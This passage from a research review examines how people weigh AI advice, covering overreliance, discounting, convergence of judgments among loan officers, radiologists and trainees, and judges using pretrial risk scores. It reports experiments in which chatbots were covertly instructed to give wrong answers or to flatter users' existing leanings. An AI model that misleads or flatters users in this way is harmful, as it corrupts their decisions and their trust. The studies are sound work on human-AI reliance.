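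Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large impact on real life. This is somewhat reassuring about judges and doctors, but less so about people who approve routine cases all day and rarely see the consequences.

Even at the top of the range, about three workers in four would reject a given piece of absurd advice, so a majority vote would usually reject it too, but the bank doesn't hold a vote. The advice also causes errors that the officers wouldn't otherwise have made, all in cases that the model gets wrong.

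### Discounting advice that is right

When the advice is better than the person's own judgment, people often use too little of it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the result depended heavily on which of the two was better. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 where the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone where the AI was better.

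If an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can match its accuracy by always following its advice. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone on a yes-or-no task, the person must have overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly.

This pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), which would put the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone (0.18 to 0.52). This interval includes the old figure of 0.23, so the shortfall may not have grown. The new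 set also includes creative tasks and measures of speed, where a shortfall needn't mean that anyone rejected good advice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why people fail to benefit from good advice. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probabilities of diseases in chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an algorithm first published in 2019. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists. When the radiologists saw the algorithm's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions but did not become more accurate on average.

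Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds without AI)

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, and the logarithm turns the combining of evidence into addition. Ideally both multipliers would be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is as likely as not, and the AI's prediction favours disease by four to one. Full weight on that evidence would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. With a multiplier of 0.26, it rises only to about 59%. (These multipliers need not add up to one, so 0.26 isn't a weight on advice in the earlier sense.)

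Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would not by itself have cancelled the gain, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still improves. But the radiologists also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. When the AI put the chance of disease at between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas correctly combining the prediction with their own reading would have lowered them. The AI therefore helped when it predicted with confidence that a disease was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. This is a problem for the usual argument for keeping a human in the loop, which relies on the person most when the AI's prediction is uncertain.

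*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also points to discounting, citing a systematic review that found underreliance to be more common than overreliance. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from a study of how people combine advice with their own judgment. Discounting does have a benefit for a group, because it keeps more of the members' errors independent.

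Radiologists can also rely too much on AI advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and co-authors, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI cut some radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. This is compatible with Agarwal's result, because Dratsch's figures cover only cases with wrong advice, while Agarwal's multiplier describes the average response to all advice, most of it useful. The same person can give good advice too little weight and still be misled by bad advice.

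### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot answers in fluent prose, and people choose whether to ask it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting quick answer that is wrong. Participants could consult OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o in a window beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short rationale. The first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, produced these results.

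| | No AI available | AI gives right answers | AI gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Consultations in which people followed it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who consulted the AI followed it four times in five when it was wrong. It misled them less often than that, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided. Shaw and Nave did not collect a first judgment, but the control group allows a rough correction. If those who consulted the AI would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, right answers raised their accuracy from 46% to about 92%, and wrong answers cut it to about 19%. On that assumption, wrong advice made people miss about six in ten of the questions they would have got right. Relative AI reliance would be about 0.85 and relative self-reliance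 about 0.4. These sum to about 1.25, which indicates a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

"Surrender" may be a harsh word for this. Nobody told the participants that the assistant would be wrong about half the time, and trusting a chatbot on a short puzzle is usually sensible. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational. Their third experiment partly tests this, because half of its 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%). So people can become more selective. This group still accepted most of the wrong answers, but it had only six assisted puzzles in which to learn.

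### What makes people follow more or less

That experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. Agarwal and colleagues found that paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, which hints that the feedback helped more than the money. If so, many workplaces lack the more useful of the two. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approved loan defaults, and never learns whether a refused one would have.

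In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under time pressure, people consulted the AI slightly less often (50% of puzzles, against 54% without the limit) and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72% against 75%). They followed fewer of its right answers (67% against 80%), perhaps partly because some ran out of time. Time pressure hurt performance with and without the AI, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it made people less selective about which advice they followed.

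People who overestimate their own ability make worse use of advice, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). Access to a chatbot can also inflate confidence. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the AI and 65% without it, and confidence did not fall significantly as people received more wrong answers from the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied on a chatbot's advice wrote more detailed responses but failed to check its output thoroughly and missed key information. A supervisor could easily mistake these longer responses for more careful work.

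People also differ a great deal in how readily they follow AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the AI. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had odds about three quarters lower.

Professional experience reduced the effect of the wrong mammogram suggestions but did not eliminate it. Experience also did not reliably predict which of Agarwal's radiologists would benefit from the AI, but how well they judged their own accuracy did.

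Hard cases are more worrying, because people need the most help with them and are least able to check that help. Raees and Papangelis note that people without expertise rely more heavily on AI as tasks become more complex. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a system in which a model passes the items it is least sure of to people for their independent judgment and answers the rest itself. It passed on 122 test items, and its own answer was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. People who directly saw model outputs adopted wrong answers more often than not.

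People respond to an adviser's track record. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which participants adjusted their reliance to a system's accuracy without being told what it was. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an experiment in which trust fell as the AI made more errors and did not fully recover when the AI improved. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. This result suggests that people will catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when it makes few of them.

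In the field experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), workers followed AI advice less when an evaluator could see how often they did so. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and offered some of them a second job at double pay based on an evaluator's ratings. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Theories of reputation suggest the reverse, that people with careers at stake will lean on shared advice more than people in a laboratory do. The workers feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. They had reason to fear this, because when Almog later had some of them rate one another, they penalised three extra switches to the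 AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

This result doesn't refute the reputation theories, because the evaluator never saw a worker overrule the AI on a particular case and turn out to be wrong. A loan officer whose manager reviews every failed loan risks being caught in that mistake, as well as looking dependent on the AI. Which of these the officer fears more probably depends on what the employer records.

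### Whether explanations help

Experiments have mostly not supported the main hope behind explanations, which is that people who can see why a model recommends refusing a loan, for example, might notice when its reasons are bad. Among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis list explanations that use similar examples, explanations that highlight features of the case, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Kokje and colleagues describe the wider evidence as very mixed, with some studies finding better performance, some no change and some more overreliance.

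Yet in *AutoAnalysis*, AI that gave an explanation improved on unaided human performance by more than AI that did not. The comparison is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways, but it need not conflict with the other findings. *Explain To Decide* reports research in which explanations affected how readily people accepted right advice (relative AI reliance) but had no significant effect on how well they resisted wrong advice (relative self-reliance). If explanations make people more willing to accept a recommendation, and most recommendations are right, accuracy goes up even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a case from disinformation detection, where written explanations made non-experts more accurate overall but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

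An explanation of this kind would mainly lead the bank's officers to give the advice more weight. Each officer would probably do better, but more of the remaining errors would come from the model. This is harder to avoid with chatbots, which usually give a rationale without being asked and can produce a fluent one for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

### One person at a time

Most of these experiments took place in conditions unlike those in a workplace such as a bank. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd-workers as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Mistakes usually had minor consequences for participants, and they had no colleagues to consult or to differ from. The share of advice that was wrong also varied, from about half in Shaw and Nave's puzzles to 7.5% in Kokje's face-matching task, and people adjust their reliance on advice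 to the error rate they encounter. No single estimate from these studies of how much weight people give AI advice will apply to every workplace.

The average weight people give to AI advice does not determine how accurate they are as a group, even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose a hundred loan officers each see the same hundred wrong recommendations, would have decided every case correctly alone, and accept 20% of the recommendations on average. If 20 trusting officers accept all of them and the other 80 accept none, the majority is right on every application. If instead every officer accepts the bad advice on the same 20 hard applications and rejects the rest, the majority is wrong on those 20. An experiment that reports only the average rate of overreliance would give 20% in both cases. Shaw and Nave's results on trust suggest something like the first case, and the evidence on difficulty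 suggests something like the second.

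## Experiments on whether shared advice makes people's judgments alike

To tell twenty trusting officers apart from a whole staff that fails on the same hard applications, researchers have to give many people the same cases and the same advice, then compare their mistakes with one another's and with those of people who had no advice. Of the few experiments that do this, two reach opposite conclusions, one using everyday photographs and the other using lung scans. A third, larger experiment instead measures how far apart people end up when they initially leaned in opposite directions.

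### Photographs and the "Borg" result

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied what they call unique human knowledge, meaning what a person knows that the AI does not. In the bank, this would be the applications that an officer judges correctly and the model gets wrong. They used a mathematical model, experiments, and simulations of groups built from the experimental data. AI advice made people's choices more accurate and more alike, but it reduced their unique knowledge. In the simulations, groups with AI advice were "far less effective" than groups without it.

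*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, by Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, reuses one of these experiments and describes its design. In August 2019, 458 online workers looked at the same 100 photographs and chose one of ten categories for each, which could require telling similar dog breeds apart. They earned five cents for each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned 146 people to get no help, 160 to see the AI's suggested category, and 152 to see the suggestion along with the AI's certainty. The AI, an image classifier called Inception v3, was right on 77% of the photographs.

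Taudien and colleagues report certainty ratings for right and wrong answers, which imply that people were right about 68% of the time alone and about 80% with either kind of advice. So the average person with advice did slightly better than the AI and much better than an unaided person. That is unusual compared with the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled.

Taudien and colleagues summarise the 2021 result more mildly than its abstract does, as an improvement for individuals "but not for (larger) groups". The difference in wording may only reflect group size. *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) showed with a theoretical model and numerical experiments that as a crowd grows, wrong advice does more harm relative to the good that correct advice does.

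For example, suppose an officer at the bank judges 70% of applications correctly when working alone, 85% when the model's advice is correct, and 40% when it is wrong. The model is right on 80% of applications, and officers make errors independently apart from the effect of its advice. A panel of officers decides by majority vote.

| Officers on the panel | Right without advice | Right when advice is correct | Right when advice is wrong | Right overall with advice |
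|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 78% | 94% | 35% | 82% |
| 11 | 92% | almost 100% | 25% | 85% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

One piece of wrong advice lowers a single officer's accuracy by twice as much as one piece of correct advice raises it. For a panel of eleven, the drop is about nine times as large as the gain. The larger panel would have been right on most applications without advice, so correct advice can add little, while wrong advice turns most of the panel against the right answer. With these numbers, advice helps panels of up to five and harms panels of seven or more.

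This result depends heavily on the assumption that officers are right only 40% of the time when the advice is wrong. If they were right 60% of the time, a large panel would overrule nearly all of the bad advice. Shared advice harms a majority vote most when it leaves most people wrong on the cases the model gets wrong.

The AI's suggestion also made people more certain of their answers, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale when they were wrong but by only about 0.11 when they were right. The simulated groups pooled answers without discussion. In a real meeting, as Taudien and colleagues point out, a confident member may dominate less certain ones, so a wrong suggestion that makes people more confident could do more harm than the simulations show. Showing the AI's certainty removed the extra confidence in wrong answers. But Fügener and colleagues had found that it also made people accept fewer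 of the AI's correct suggestions and did little to protect unique human knowledge.

Unlike a 2026 chatbot, Inception v3 picked the most likely label from a fixed list, provided no reasons, and gave everyone the same answer. A current model would probably label these photographs more accurately, leaving fewer wrong answers for people to share, but it might also produce persuasive arguments for the remaining ones. The size of the loss in 2021 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a current tool, although the mechanism should still apply.

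The mechanism also operates without AI. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, and tracked how much public information each user viewed before making a forecast. The more users viewed, the less weight they gave their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the group's consensus became less accurate because it left out useful private information.

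### Chats that brought opposite camps closer

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is closer to the way people use AI now. Their participants, recruited in March 2026, each did ten of 30 tasks, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, estimating a tax bill, and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then had no chat in some tasks, an ordinary chat with an AI model in others, and in the rest a chat with a model instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats used OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and lasted about three minutes.

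Without a chat, the average final choices of people who had first leaned up and people who had first leaned down were 1.03 standard deviations apart. An ordinary chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and the two groups moved towards each other by roughly equal amounts. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the decrease was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, the gap widened significantly in one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

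Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, including economists, psychologists and computer scientists, and 82.3% predicted that a chatbot that favoured people's leanings would push the camps apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. This comparison is fair because it uses stated confidence instead of choices in the three yes-or-no tasks, which reduces the estimated convergence to 0.13 standard deviations. But the researchers had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have led them to expect more harm from it.

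The proposed explanation is that people learned something from the chats and corrected for the model's flattery. For example, suppose the model's unbiased estimate of a borrower's chance of default is 50%, but flattery shifts its answer five points toward the view of the officer asking. An officer who leans high gets 55%, and one who leans low gets 45%. If both expect a five-point shift, they can correct for it and recover the 50% estimate. If the shift is ten points and they still correct for five, they end up with 55% and 45%, so they converge less. Officers who don't realise that the answers are shifted end up with the same two figures even when the shift is only five points.

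The results mostly fit this account. With the more sycophantic chatbot, convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who used AI at least weekly, and who presumably knew its habits, converged more than others. Convergence did not depend on how long people chatted, which counts against the idea that they converged simply because they had more time to think. However, much of this evidence is correlational, because the experiment did not randomly vary how many facts a chatbot gave.

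The results for the more sycophantic chatbot also show that some differences between people aren't worth preserving. It left the two camps about as far apart as no chat did, but it stated fewer facts than the ordinary chatbot and gave the correct answer less often. If a bank used such a tool to keep its officers' judgments varied, the variety would come partly from information the tool left out.

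A narrower gap between camps does not show that they share an error. Suppose one camp of officers puts the chance of default at 10% on average and the other puts it at 30%, and after a chat the averages are 12% and 28%. The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 16, but if the camps are equally large, the average of all the officers is still 20%. If the true chance is 20%, both camps have become more accurate. If it is 40%, the first camp has become more accurate and the second less accurate.

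The accuracy gain of 0.12 standard deviations comes from the seven tasks classified as objective in the experiment, and it measures only the size of people's errors. Errors can shrink while becoming more correlated, as they did for the bank's independent officers. So this experiment is good evidence that ordinary chatbots don't push opposite camps further apart, but only weak evidence about whether people who use them make similar errors.

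### Trainees reading the same scans

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors directly and found that AI advice reduced them. They ran two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees, who were new to reading scans, judged whether each of 30 chest scans showed a malignant or a benign growth. Surgery later confirmed that half of the growths were malignant, and the other half had not changed significantly over three years. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

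All the trainees attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten other cases, which the same instructor taught by video. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 84 people to each of four groups. The first group never saw the AI's output. The second saw it for the ten workshop cases but read the 30 test scans without it. The third did the workshop without the AI but saw its output while reading the test scans, and the fourth saw it both times. The output consisted of an outline around the growth, a probability of cancer, and seven measurements such as volume and location.

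For each mistake a trainee made, He and colleagues counted how many others in the same group had misread that scan. The trainee's common-error score is the average of these counts. For example, a trainee who misread two scans, one that five others also misread and one that six others did, scores 5.5. The researchers also formed every possible three-person committee within each group and took a majority vote on each scan.

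| | No AI | AI in training only | AI during the task only | AI both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 67.8% | 71.0% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Common-error score | 47.1 | 41.3 | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| Score if mistakes fell on scans at random | 27 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| Accuracy of three-person committees | 70.5% | 73.3% | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| Committee accuracy if members erred independently | 75.6% | 79.7% | 84.9% | 90.8% |

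The common-error score is a flawed measure of similarity because it falls whenever people make fewer mistakes, even if those mistakes overlap at least as much as chance would predict. The row for random mistakes (83 colleagues multiplied by the group's error rate) gives a rough correction. AI during the task cut the score by about 21 points, and greater accuracy accounts for only about six of them, so most of the fall reflects less overlap in people's mistakes. If everyone in a group were equally accurate, the scores would correspond to an error consistency (κ) of about 0.36 without AI and 0.09 with AI during the task.

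As a result, forming committees of three raised accuracy more for trainees who had AI during the task (about 7 percentage points) than for those without it (less than 3 points).

Part of the reason is that the unaided trainees shared a bias. The reported accuracy and detection rates imply that they saw cancer in about 43% of the benign scans. With AI help during the task, that fell to about 20%, but the share of cancers missed rose from 21% to 29%. The choice of scans also encouraged overlap in the trainees' errors. A panel of doctors had picked ten easy, ten medium and ten hard scans, and beginners who have just taken the same short course will tend to fail on the same hard ones.

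The trainees also judged the AI's advice for themselves. Those who had the AI only during the task rejected 67% of its wrong classifications and 23% of its right ones. They were therefore almost as accurate on the five scans that the AI got wrong (67%) as on the other 25 (77%), and the AI's mistakes created little shared pattern in their own. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, by comparison, participants rejected only about a fifth of the wrong answers they received.

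Several features of the design may have encouraged this independence. The researchers warned trainees that the AI could be wrong and that the diagnosis was their own responsibility. The AI gave a probability instead of a verdict, so some of its wrong classifications could have had probabilities near 50%. The researchers also offered a prize of about $29 to the top 3% of performers, a kind of reward few workplaces use. Trainees can't win such a prize by copying the AI if many others copy it too, so those who want to win have a reason to look for its mistakes.

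The second experiment, with 240 trainees, tested whether the benefit lasts after the AI is removed. One group had AI for the first 15 scans only. On the last 15, which everyone read without help, this group was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. Its common-error score was 18.4, compared with 31.9, which by the same rough conversion gives a κ of about 0.12, compared with 0.23. The group had no advice on these scans, so its members had probably learned something from comparing the AI's earlier readings with their own. The result is encouraging for people at the start of a career, but it covers a single session, not years of reliance.

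He and colleagues are more worried about AI in training, which they say makes trainees' reasoning more alike. The evidence for that is mixed. Committees of trainees who had AI only in the workshop fell 6.4 points short of what they would have achieved if their errors were independent, compared with 5.1 points for trainees without AI. But the trainees with AI had a lower common-error score, and their errors overlapped slightly less even after the correction for accuracy. The shortfall can grow even when errors overlap less, because more accurate people have more to gain from pooling their judgments, and the same overlap reduces that gain by more. In the second experiment, the corrected overlap was about the same with a simpler version of AI training as without AI. AI training seems to have preserved most of the existing similarity, and there is little sign that it added any.

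These results come from beginners, one diagnostic task and one AI system. The committees were formed only in the calculations, so their members never had to persuade each other. The AI was wrong on only five scans, so a few unusually persuasive mistakes could have changed the result considerably.

### Why the photographs and the scans disagree

The disagreement is surprising because the two experiments look so similar. Unaided people were right about 68% of the time in both. The AI was right on 77% of the photographs and 83% of the scans, so the trainees shared somewhat fewer wrong suggestions. That difference helps explain the disagreement, but it seems too small to reverse the result.

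How much people's errors overlapped before they saw any advice probably matters more. Unaided trainees gained little from pooling because they misread the same scans. Pooling must have worked well without AI for the photographs. Individuals with advice were right about 80% of the time, and groups of them presumably did at least as well. If large unaided groups did better than that, pooling must have added more than 12 percentage points to the 68% their members scored alone. The people judging photographs therefore resemble the independent officers in the algebra, and the trainees resemble the officers with a shared bias. The unaided trainees' correlation was about 0.36, far above the algebra's break-even value of about 0.11, although that value applied to numerical estimates and large groups and so doesn't transfer exactly.

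The number of possible answers also affects how errors combine. Everyone who misreads a scan as malignant or benign gives the same wrong answer, whereas people who mislabeled a photograph could choose any of nine wrong labels. Suppose only 35% of people label a photograph correctly and the rest are spread evenly across the wrong labels, about 7% on each. The group's most popular label will be right even though most members are wrong. If half of the people then switch to a wrong label that the AI suggests, that label gets more than half of the votes and the correct one gets about 18%. Real mistakes are less scattered than this, because people confuse breeds that look alike. Even so, advice is more able to create a shared error when people would otherwise have made many different ones.

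The experiments also differ in what people could do with the advice. Accepting a suggested label means copying it, but a trainee who sees an outline, a probability and seven measurements can combine them with the scan in many ways. This may be why trainees were still usually right when the AI was wrong, which is what a large group needs to overrule bad advice.

Group size probably doesn't explain the conflict, although He and colleagues pooled only three people at a time and wrong advice harms small groups least. Larger groups gain most when errors overlap little, so pooling more people would probably have increased the advantage of the trainees who had AI during the task.

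Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the measures. Unique human knowledge counts only the cases that the AI gets wrong, so it includes the knowledge lost through advice but not the shared mistakes that advice corrects. The common-error score covers all mistakes. Both measures can fall in the same data. Suppose all hundred officers misjudge application 1 because of a common blind spot, and all of them judge application 2 correctly. The model is right on the first and wrong on the second, and on each application a random half of the officers follow it.

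| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Officers wrong on application 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Officers wrong on application 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Average individual accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Officers who know what the model doesn't | 100 | 50 |
| Common-error score | 99 | 49 |

The officers have lost half of their unique knowledge according to the measure in the Borg study, but their mistakes are only about half as widely shared according to the measure in the cancer study. Both descriptions are correct. But the difference in measures can't explain the whole conflict, because both studies also looked at the accuracy of pooled judgments, which advice reduced in the Borg study and improved in the cancer study.

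An employer could check the details that determine which result applies to its workplace. The bank's officers resemble the trainees in that they choose between two answers and took the same training course. But if the screen shows them only "approve" or "refuse", and they must get through a hundred applications a day, they may use the advice more like the participants in the photograph experiment. The bank would learn most from measuring how often its officers are right on applications that the model gets wrong, with and without the model's advice.

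### Ideas are a different case

The evidence that AI makes people more alike is more consistent for creative work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that access to ideas from a language model helped people write short stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more similar to one another. Lennart Meincke and his co-authors (2025) reanalysed brainstorming experiments and found that people who used ChatGPT produced a less varied pool of ideas. These findings don't carry over directly to decisions about loans or scans. A company that collects ideas usually wants a few excellent ones from a wide range, so a repeated idea adds nothing, whereas two doctors who reach the same correct diagnosis do the patient no harm. The model also supplies raw material for a story, but it usually only comments on a choice that a loan officer or doctor already has to make.

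## Records of tools in use: courts, hospitals, hiring, rents and forecasting

Judges, doctors and recruiters decide thousands of real cases, answer for the results, and may use the same tool for years. Experiments mostly lack these conditions. Records show how often these people overrule the tool, but it is harder to tell from the records whether the overrides are any good, or whether users' judgments have become more alike, because usually only one person decides each case.

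### How far judges follow risk scores

The best evidence comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant without payment or to require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to go free. In dozens of places, the judge sees the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, and a recommendation that a local formula derives from them.

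Two trials tested what difference this makes by randomising whether the judge saw the assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could count how often judges matched it without seeing it. The percentages below follow from the published counts and shares.

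| | Dane County, not shown | Dane County, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge imposes bail when the tool favours release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge releases when the tool opposes release | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| All cases that end in cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation made judges about six percentage points more likely to match it, both in Dane County, where judges were more lenient than the tool, and in Utah, where they were far harsher. A court that knew only that its judges matched the tool 76% of the time would greatly overestimate the tool's influence, because most of those matches would have happened without it.

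These rates measure agreement with the tool, not agreement among judges. A net shift of six points suggests no large change in how alike judges are, although it could hide decisions that moved in opposite directions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often overrode the tools, and found no evidence that judges used the scores as a shortcut. By contrast, Shaw and Nave's participants accepted four in five of a chatbot's wrong answers. But most of the court tools are simple points systems that give a number and a recommendation, and judges have plenty of practice at the task. A chatbot that argued for its recommendation might have more influence.

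### What the overrides are worth

It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to overrule the tool, because outcomes exist only for the defendants whom judges release. If a judge detains someone the tool would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble.

Random assignment partly solves this. The records show when a judge mistakenly releases someone who then offends, but not when a judge mistakenly requires bail from someone who would have behaved well if released. The number of these unrecorded mistakes equals the number of people who would have behaved well if released, minus the number who were released and did behave well. Nobody knows the first number, but it should be the same in both arms of a randomised trial, so it cancels out when researchers compare the arms. They can therefore tell whether the score changed the number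 of mistakes, but not how many there were.

In Dane County, the score made no significant difference to judges' accuracy, but the judges' overrides helped on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who didn't need it. Replacing the judges with a large language model also gave worse results.

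Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a large mid-Atlantic city. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 with the help of a locally developed tool. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues evaluated the overrides by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that judge with a rule that releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Whichever released group less often missed court or got arrested again reflected the better decisions. The judge will have detained some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so the outcomes for those people are missing. But the court assigned cases to judges more or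 less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show how such defendants behave when free. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released all the low-scoring defendants.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they used their discretion, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. These figures depend on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, based on best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants.

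The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different tools and cities and ask different questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it against the tool if it recommends bail too readily. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well the tool ranks defendants by risk. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still set the cutoff for recommending bail at the wrong level of risk.

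The better and worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled the tool about equally often, and for defendants who seemed similar. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

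So overruling a tool isn't by itself evidence of useful independence. When several judges overreact to an out-of-state address, their overrides replace the tool's shared errors with a shared human error. Overrides that are close to random do keep decisions varied, but nobody combines several judges' decisions on a bail case, so defendants are treated inconsistently and the errors don't average out. The court would gain by relying only on its best judges, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them.

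Some overrides have a benefit that the misconduct rate doesn't measure. When a judge releases a defendant whom the tool would detain, the court learns how the defendant behaves after release, which it can't learn when a judge detains someone the tool would release. Hedden and Raghavan thought a single algorithm might lack this kind of exploration.

### The same tool with different judges

Judges who see the same kind of recommendation can still make very different decisions. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that 15% of judges followed advice to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who frequently followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, with no difference in reoffending. A judge's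 area, previous job and age explained some of the variation, but half remained unexplained.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) likewise reported very large variation between judges in how they used risk assessments in Kentucky and Virginia. Both results show that giving a whole court system the same tool doesn't make its judges decide by the same standard. Large differences in overall strictness, a form of noise, remain. Neither result shows how far apart the judges would have been without the tool.

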